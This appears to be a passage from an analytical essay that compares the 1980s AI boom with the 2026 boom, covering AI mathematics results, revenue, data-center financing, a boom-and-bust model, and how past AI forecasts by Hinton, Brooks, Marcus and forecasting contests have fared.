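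Today's forecasters have filled in part of the missing step with two results that nobody had in the 1980s. The Chinchilla formula relates computing power to a model's prediction error, and METR's trend tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Forecasters still assume the final step, from long software tasks to the full range of human intellectual work, as Moravec did.

### What AI did in 2026

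Critics of earlier booms complained that demonstrations did not generalize, and they were usually right. The robot Shakey could barely navigate a corridor, and Watson's skill at quizzes was of little use in cancer care. Results from 2026 are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because some of the problems had no known answer for a model to copy.

In May, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found the counterexample.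 Lighthill's main objection to early AI was that its programs depended on search and failed when there were too many possibilities, a problem this result avoided. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

GPT-6 Astra has also scored near the maximum on some tests meant to resist memorization. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments, and about 98% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called the model "a meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learned.

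Mathematics has clear rules and checkable answers, so results there do not show that AI can do less well-defined work. TasteVal, a test that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, comes closer to showing this. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

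Models did worse on METR's own tests of judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November update of METR's measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Still, there was some progress on the first task, where the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had been "clearly below".

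The same model beat experts at choosing experiments but struggled to design a useful test. This is probably in part because an experiment produces a measurable result, while a new test's value depends on what its prospective users think of it, which gives reinforcement learning much less usable feedback. If this explanation is right, promises about software, mathematics and measurable research deserve less skepticism than promises about management, policy or other fields where people disagree about what counts as success.

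### Stalls and crashes

The 1980s boom stalled partly because its method could not be scaled up. Language models would stall in the same way only if larger training runs stopped reducing error or lower error stopped improving the models' abilities, and neither has happened so far.

A shortage of money or electricity would slow progress without stopping it. By the corrected formula, if the computing power of the largest training runs quadrupled every year, the reducible error would halve about every 2.8 years. If computing power only doubled every year, halving the error would take about 5.6 years. Promised results would come later, perhaps much later, but researchers would still know how to get them.

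Investors could lose a great deal of money in the meantime. *Toward a new AI winter?* presents a mathematical model in which a technology's potential never shrinks, yet excessive investment still produces booms and busts because supply and spending overshoot demand. A scaling law predicts an AI model's error, but not what customers will pay for the improvement or whether they will pay before a company's loans fall due.

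## Whether wide use and large revenue prevent a bust

AI companies now earn very large revenues, which most expert-system companies never did, but their costs are also much larger. Technology companies are borrowing to build data centers that will pay off only if AI revenue keeps growing fast.

### The two booms compared

| | 1980s | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly investment | About $1 billion in 1985 ($3 billion in 2026 prices) | About $840 billion on US data centers and their equipment |
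| Share of US GDP | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| Yearly revenue | Billions of dollars for the whole industry in 1988 (each billion is worth about $2.8 billion now) | Close to $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone |
| Use | Several hundred expert systems in industry | More than a billion people |
| Who pays | Governments, large companies, venture investors | Subscribers, businesses, technology companies, shareholders, lenders |

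The $840 billion figure comes from economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) and includes data centers for ordinary cloud computing. He estimates that spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, about half the total. Even that is more than 50 times AI investment's share of GDP in 1985. The revenue figure adds OpenAI's rate in November to four times Anthropic's revenue from April to June, so it is probably too low by now.

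### Income from many customers

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. According to *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026), its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The loss in the headline was mostly an accounting effect of a rise in the value of bonds that convert into Anthropic shares. The operating loss, which excludes this effect, was $693 million for the half year. Anthropic therefore spent about $1.04 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $2.76 in 2025. LeCun's claim that investors in effect subsidize AI customers was true of Anthropic in 2025, but much less so by mid-2026.

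More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. None of them alone can end Anthropic's income the way DARPA ended its speech research program. But 250 payments of $100,000 come to only $25 million, so Anthropic could still depend heavily on its largest customers. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and that many of the largest have no long-term contract. Most customers pay for what they use, so they could cut their spending within weeks.

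Revenue can stall without a crisis. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not risen for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. Two months is too short a period to show that demand has peaked, and some customers may have moved to competitors. Still, $50 billion a year is disappointing only if a company had planned to spend more than that.

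### Spending ahead of revenue

Much of the money in the boom goes to chipmakers first. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, and company-wide net income of $65.3 billion. Data-center customers paid Nvidia more than twice as much in that quarter as OpenAI now takes in over a year. Some of those customers, such as Google and Meta, also use the chips for advertising and search, so AI subscriptions do not have to cover the whole cost.

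Nvidia's customers have become more varied. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts sales to the largest cloud companies at $60.1 billion. Another $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses. This variety may protect Nvidia less than it seems to, because smaller cloud companies often rent their chips to the same few AI laboratories. Nvidia's supply commitments also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, so a sudden fall in orders would quickly hurt its suppliers or leave it with chips it could not sell.

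In 2025, capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, exceeded $400 billion, up from about $97 billion five years earlier, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. That would be more than the cash their businesses generate, for the first time, so these companies, the largest buyers, could not pay for all of it from current income.

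Companies make up the difference partly with arrangements that keep debt off their own accounts. Suppose a technology company wants a data center that costs $10 billion. It forms a joint venture with an investment fund, and the venture borrows $8 billion, builds the data center and rents it to the technology company. The company's own debt hardly changes, but the lenders depend on the rent it pays. If the company can end the lease after five years, the lenders may have to find another tenant for a data center full of outdated chips.

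Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American buildout will cost about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would be 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the canal, railroad, electricity, highway or telecommunications booms took. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center is computing equipment, which ages much faster than a railroad. Buyers of bankrupt railroads got track that stayed useful for decades, but buyers of a bankrupt data center would soon have to replace most of what they bought.

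AI laboratories have also made large spending commitments. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on computing over about a decade, according to Dina, and about 80% of that either can't be canceled or must be paid regardless of use. The total averages about $52 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in mid-2026. Anthropic can meet these commitments if its sales keep growing, or perhaps even if they level off a little above that level, but it could not do so for long if sales halved.

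For now, investors are still willing to provide money. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That is about 32 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Buyers at this price need much more growth, and they could lose money even if they are right about the technology, as buyers of Cisco shares did in 2000.

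### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon. Critics call such deals circular. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab that spends it all on the company's servers, the company reports $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid anything.

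The Anthropic deals are only partly circular. Amazon's investments could cover at most 30% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, or about 35% of the $114.5 billion that Anthropic has promised Google. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors. The greater danger is that a supplier whose customer failed would lose both its sales and its investment at once.

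### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the NANDA project at MIT, is the most widely quoted evidence that companies gain little from AI. Some people who cite its main figure say that 95% of organizations got no measurable return, while others, including a senator, say that 95% of companies' pilot projects are failing. The second claim does not follow from the report's figures.

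The NANDA researchers reviewed about 300 publicly described AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. They then estimated, for two kinds of tool, how many organizations had reached each stage.

| Stage | General chatbots | Custom-built or specialized tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put them into successful use | 40% | 5% |

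Most organizations had never tried a specialized tool. Of those that had piloted one, one in four succeeded, compared with four in five of those that had piloted a general chatbot. A pilot counted as a success if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a specialized tool that saved people a little time could count as a failure. The sample was small and not random. NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, so it had some interest in finding existing tools inadequate.

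Larger surveys from 2026 are more reliable. In one, three central banks and an Australian university asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries the same questions. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the survey, reports that 69% of businesses used AI. The survey's working paper, *Firm Data on AI*, adds that more than 80% of firms had seen no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. This result may be less discouraging than NANDA's figure, because a company can find a tool worth its price long before the tool changes the company's total output.

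Other surveys find much less use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, though 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Most American firms are very small, and a count of firms gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank. Some employees also use chatbots that their employers have not adopted.

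### Productivity and the pace of institutions

Companies will keep paying for AI in the long run only if it helps them produce more. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University thinks it has begun to do so. He estimates that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). His case rests partly on the government's revision of the number of new jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy kept growing even with fewer new jobs than first reported, so each worker must have produced more.

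Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects changes that began before generative AI spread. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

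The Federal Reserve economists have the better explanation of national productivity growth in 2025, since a tool that most firms barely used is unlikely to have nearly doubled it. But 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026, because Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, and any gains from customers' work with its newer agents would appear only in later statistics.

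Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason to expect further delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital, for example, may need new rules on liability and new ways of dividing work before it gains much from a better model. The three also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

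If businesses take years to adapt to AI, the technology could eventually justify the investment and still ruin some of the investors. A lender to a data center needs repayment on a fixed schedule, but the tenant's customers may take ten years to reorganize. Programming is the main exception so far, because software companies have adopted agents within months. The risk to lenders depends on how many other industries can move that fast.

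### A model of repeated booms and busts

Roman and Bertolotti show in *Toward a new AI winter?* how a market can crash repeatedly even though demand for its products is real. The core of their model is three equations for how supply, demand and investment change over time:

- change in supply = b × investment − d × supply
- change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand / market size) − α × supply × demand
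- change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

The product α × supply × demand represents sales. Sales use up demand and attract investment, and a higher α means that both happen faster. The letters b, c, d and r are fixed rates: investment adds to supply at rate b, old investment and old supply fade at rates c and d, and unmet demand recovers at rate r. A boom and bust develops like this:

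1. Demand is high, so the first products sell well and investment rises.
2. Investment takes time to increase supply, and money keeps arriving in the meantime.
3. The new supply satisfies demand faster than demand can recover, so sales fall.
4. Investment dries up and supply shrinks.
5. Unmet demand builds up again, and the next boom begins.

Whether this happens depends on α. With the paper's values for the other rates and a market size of 100, supply dies out if α is below 0.001, because sales attract too little investment to maintain it. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles at a steady level. Above about 0.005, the booms and busts continue indefinitely.

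The full model links ten technologies, each with about five neighbors, and lets the market for each one grow:

change in market size = σ × (demand for related technologies − demand for this one), or zero if that is negative

The rate σ measures how strongly progress in one technology enlarges the market for others. With α at 0.001, the linked markets settle down when σ is also 0.001 but go through irregular booms and busts when σ is 0.005. A larger market makes demand recover faster after a bust, which sets off a bigger rush of investment, so growth makes the next bust worse.

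Roman and Bertolotti chose the values in these equations to illustrate typical behavior, rather than fitting them to AI investment. They compared the resulting curves by eye with data on computer chips, language models and 6.1 million sales of digital collectibles called NFTs. The NFT market looks like the model's unstable form, but many other models also produce irregular peaks. Because nobody has measured α or σ for AI, no one can use the model to tell which side of the threshold AI is on or when a bust would come.

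The unstable version also ends with demand falling to zero, even while the potential market is at its largest. That may be realistic for digital collectibles, but it's hard to imagine for software that people use at work every day. The model may be too optimistic about investment, however, because its investors respond to current sales, whereas today's investors are paying, partly with borrowed money, for sales they expect years from now. The model is most useful as a reply to the claim that real and growing demand rules out a crash.

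### If investment halved

If investment halved, that would be a severe market crash, but spending would fall only to about its 2025 level, so total computing capacity would probably keep growing at first. If companies replace chips after five years, the chips they retire in 2027 would be from 2022, when they were buying far fewer.

A bust would disrupt the training of new models more than existing products. Carollo and colleagues explain that laboratories divide their computing power between research, training and serving customers. A laboratory short of money would protect its service to customers, because that brings in revenue, and would postpone its largest training runs. Better methods could make up for part of the delay. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory with half its former computing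 power for training could match its old results after about eight months. But the rate would probably fall, because researchers find better methods by running many experiments, which also need chips.

Researchers could be more exposed to a bust than they were in the 1980s. Few established AI professors seem to have left the field during that decade's AI winter. Senator notes that the cost of large models has since drawn researchers from universities into companies, and companies can lay people off within weeks. Some of those laid off would find work at other companies or return to universities, but they would lose access to the largest computers.

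After a bust, customers could keep using existing models, though sellers that need to cover their costs might charge more. Prices could also fall, because a lender that took over a failed company's data center would rather rent it out cheaply than leave it idle. Surviving laboratories would benefit, as internet companies did from cheap fiber-optic cable after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. Chips lose their value sooner than cable, so the benefit would not last as long.

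The wider economy would probably survive such a crash too, which matters because AI companies depend on their customers' budgets. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data-center boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6%. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is much milder than a recession. Furman stresses that this is only one model. It assumes that a fall has roughly the opposite effect of a rise, but a wave of defaults on data-center loans could do more damage.

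A crash would become an AI winter only if funding and interest stayed low for years, and revenue makes this much less likely. If OpenAI and Anthropic lost half their sales and spent only a tenth of the rest on research, they would still spend nearly $5 billion a year, more than all AI investment in 1985, adjusted for inflation. Research costs far more now, so that money would fund much smaller projects than today's. But the laboratories of the 1970s and 1980s had almost no income of their own to keep them going when public agencies and investors withdrew.

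### Senator's three endings

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, a technology fails to meet inflated expectations, companies shut down their pilot projects, and researchers avoid the name "AI" when they apply for funding. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In explosion, the boom proves justified and the technology transforms the world.

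Disillusionment across the whole field now looks unlikely, because too many customers already pay for AI they find useful. Senator hopes the boom will end in realism, but debt makes a gradual slowdown harder. A company that pays for data centers from its profits can build fewer of them next year, but one that has signed contracts it can't cancel has to keep paying, and may suddenly run out of money if its sales fall only slightly short of its plan.

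His third ending can include a crash, as it did for the internet, when many shareholders lost most of their money. AI could follow the same course, with heavy losses for investors and lenders and a few years of slower progress, over which its use still grows.

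## How forecasts made during the present boom have fared

It is too early to grade predictions of how the present boom will end. But people have made many other forecasts about AI since 2012, and enough of their dates have passed to test the argument from history by checking whether someone who discounted each claim would have come closer to what happened.

### Predictions of a bust or a wall

Hanson wrote in 2016 that the boom "must soon bust" to the extent that it rested on hopes of transforming the economy. This forecast is hard to grade because it is conditional and has no date, but the boom has kept growing for ten years, which few people would call "soon". He also wrote in the same post that deep learning can't "remake the world economy in two decades". That forecast runs until 2036 and has held up so far.

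People attribute a more precise forecast to Hanson, that DeepMind's staff would fall by 20% within a year. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Another AI Winter* (2019) first reported it as his prediction, but Hanson replied that he had offered it only as a question, because a conference had asked each speaker for one that the audience could forecast. DeepMind did not shrink. The blogger separately gave a 10% chance that AI would clearly decline over the next five years or so, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance of an ambiguous result. Private investment dipped in 2022 before ChatGPT revived it, so this cautious forecast based on history did reasonably well.

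In early 2023, William Eden predicted an AI winter. Grunewald's reply, *The prospect of an AI winter*, set 2030 as the deadline for one, so the question is still open. But AI spending has grown so fast since 2023 that anyone who acted on Eden's forecast has missed most of the boom.

In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in a Nautilus article, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that making models larger would not make them trustworthy and that scaling laws might stop holding. The next month Google announced a much larger language model, PaLM, which many forecasters took as confirmation that scaling still worked. GPT-4 followed within a year. Read as a prediction about ability, the article's title proved wrong almost at once. Marcus's claim about reliability has held up better, since language models still make things up.

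Marcus's short-term forecasts have done better. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He also predicted that human-level AI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that household robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". His record for 2025 is good, though he graded it himself, and predicting that something big won't happen within a year is usually safe.

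### Radiologists

Marcus opened his 2022 article with a failed prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, who was optimistic about deep learning. In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Both dates have passed, and the United States is short of radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programs had offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

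Hinton has a point about images, as the MASAI trial of breast screening suggests. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, someone has to take responsibility for the result, and hospitals order more scans as scanning gets easier. A skeptic who had added five years to Hinton's date would still have been wrong about employment, and would have done better to doubt that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read the images.

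### Driverless cars

Rodney Brooks collected companies' forecasts for driverless cars in March 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) reported that none had come true and that companies had postponed some of the remaining dates. Daimler's chairman said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, but in November 2019 his successor announced a "reality check". In April 2019 Elon Musk promised "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020.

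General Motors' Cruise was the first to run a regular driverless service in the center of a major American city. It suspended operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. Google's sister company Waymo now leads, with Amazon's Zoox a distant second. Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in the summer of 2026, that Waymo served five major US cities in 2025 and would probably reach its goal of ten in 2026. Tesla's robotaxis still had human drivers, either inside or following in another car.

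Waymo's cars also need more help than passengers see. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a customer left open. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation from staff at once that stationary cars blocked intersections (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after several safety incidents.

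The forecasts for 2020 were about five years too early for driverless taxis in a few cities. They were much further off for Musk's million robotaxis and for the original idea of a family car that needs no driver anywhere.

### Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published predictions with specific dates about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He meant them to counter hype. Some of the most relevant are below.

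| Prediction | Brooks's date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Far off; Brooks already counts himself right |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Close, with remote human help |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
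| A robot that carries packages from a vehicle into a house | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration, according to Brooks |
| A chatbot that remembers context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns | In use by 2025 | Largely met |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models |

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. That summer he graded seven more, some of them early, leaving 19 open.

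This is the best public record of a skeptic's forecasts, but its form favors him. A prediction that something will happen "not before 2028" is wrong only if it happens sooner, so it is right even if the thing never happens. His grading is also inconsistent. When he counts cities, he accepts taxis with remote human help, and by that standard his 2032 prediction has nearly failed already. He also chose language models as what comes after deep learning, which is odd because they are a form of it.

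Brooks's forecasts were least accurate where progress depended on computing power. In January 2020, five months before GPT-3 appeared, he wrote that the results of all the extra computing since 2012 were "not very impressive" compared with what one human brain had done in the same time.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Some optimistic dates for human-level AI have passed too. Musk told The New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said AI would probably surpass the smartest person the next year or within two years. AI now beats most experts at some kinds of mathematics but still does worse than people at tasks such as grading philosophical arguments.

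Most researchers expected it to take longer. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 experts, who gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked instead about automating every occupation, which should mean much the same thing, the median was 2138. Because the wording changed the answer by 77 years, these surveys are a poor basis for discounting forecasts.

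The experts also dated 32 narrower milestones. Alexander graded these in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six had arrived earlier than forecast and six later, so the experts had shown no overall bias. But Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, notes that language and programming had advanced faster than the experts expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly. For example, the experts expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans in 2021, but it still could not in 2023.

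Grading forecasts depends partly on judgment. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) thought DeepMind's Agent57 had probably met one of the Atari video game milestones, but Alexander's table lists none of them as met.

The largest error has appeared since then. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066. AI did this in 2026, 40 years early. The full survey question specified that AI must do it routinely and on its own, so the exact year is debatable, but the experts' forecast was still decades too late.

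Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the experts expected and none later. Three of the nine came before the survey, including victory over professional poker players in 2019, which the experts expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five of the others a few months after the survey, although the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

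The count of nine early milestones and none late is weak evidence against the forecasts, because none could have been late when Alexander graded them in 2023. Every median date in the second survey was 2024 or later. His other finding is stronger evidence, because the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If all 32 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving that early, we would expect only about three to do so.

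Alexander suggests that many respondents named a delay that sounded reasonable rather than calculating one. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept naming the same delay, and not at all if they had kept naming the same date. Forecasters who habitually name a reasonable-sounding delay are too optimistic while progress is slow and too pessimistic once it speeds up.

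### Contests on language and mathematics

Forecasting contests have clearer rules than surveys, and participants have a reason to be accurate. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid skilled forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict AI's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many professional and academic subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions.

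| Test | Best score when AI first took it | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | 13% | 50% |

The forecasters thought a score above 20% on MATH was extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected even less progress. He did better the next year, when the scores for 2023 fell near the middle of his range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, however, that the Hypermind forecasters kept underestimating progress.

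A larger contest in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities they assigned to what later happened. QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
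| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters are the people most practiced at the outside view, but they did worse than the specialists on these questions. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate and weapons, so superforecasters' general skill did not carry over to AI tests.

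History can still help with AI questions. Alexander cites an analysis of 56 yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, where the crowd's forecasts beat Laplace's rule, but by less than on questions in general. Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus's AI forecasts only narrowly beat chance.

### A discount applied to 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the year's progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines that could do every job better than people by 2030. If discounting forecasts ever makes them more accurate, it should do so for a group with such high expectations.

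The table gives the median forecasts and results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and adds a discounted forecast that cuts each predicted rise by a quarter.

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Discounted forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 79.8% | 80.9% |
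| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 55.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 51.1% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 30.5% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $13.2 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

The discount improves two forecasts and worsens five. It improves the forecast for software repair, where the forecasters slightly overestimated progress, and the one for public concern, which depends on voters rather than on AI. Some starting scores were out of date because OpenAI's o3 had just raised them, but starting from the newer scores gives the same count.

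The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which grew almost fivefold when many respondents expected it to double or triple. Epoch AI points out that respondents expected only about half the actual revenue, even though they were probably more optimistic about near-term AI than almost anyone else.

### Famous mathematical problems in 2026

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

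Many of those who gave low figures cited a base rate, noting that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is 4% a year, which implies about a 9% chance of another solution by the end of 2027, close to the panel's median. But that was the rate for unaided people, so it could not reflect AI's rapid improvement at mathematics.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer code, which independent mathematicians checked with several programs. The prize rules require a wait of at least two years, so no prize can be awarded before 2028.

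Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus forecasts put a proof of the hypothesis in about 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than those dates suggest.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within days, traders raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

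### Which kinds of claim deserved a discount

Since 2021, discounting forecasts of how well AI will score on tests has mostly made those forecasts less accurate. Discounting improved forecasts about driverless cars and radiologists, and Brooks's record suggests that it helps with robots in general. A developer can raise a test score with more computing power and better training, but a driverless taxi company also has to deal with rare accidents, power cuts and city officials.

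Forecasters have underestimated spending on AI and overestimated its effect on jobs. The contestants of 2022 expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million, but GPT-4 had reportedly passed the lower figure by 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for aggressive forecasts, predicted in 2024 that AI infrastructure investment would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, put the likely total at $650 billion to $700 billion. Job losses so far have been nowhere near what Frey and Osborne considered possible in 2013.

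The reason to discount forecasts about physical technology may have little to do with AI. In the 2022 contest, experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000. Machines actually removed about 10,000. Someone forecasting household robots might therefore learn more from the history of other machines than from AI winters.

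All this evidence is selective. People remember Hinton's and Musk's predictions because they were famous, clear and wrong, and nobody has counted the dull ones that came true. Forecasting contests avoid that problem, but they often use tests that developers are already trying to beat, which makes fast progress more likely. Forecasters in these contests underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, but the same advances in language models raised all three scores, so the underestimates are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

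These results also don't show whose date for human-level AI to trust. In the 2022 contest, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, those who expected machines to surpass people at every job by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Alexander warns that people use the poor record of forecasts as an excuse to move a date in whichever direction they already favored. Evidence supports discounting forecasts about robots and hospital products, but applying the same discount to forecasts of mathematics scores would have been a mistake in most of the contests so far.
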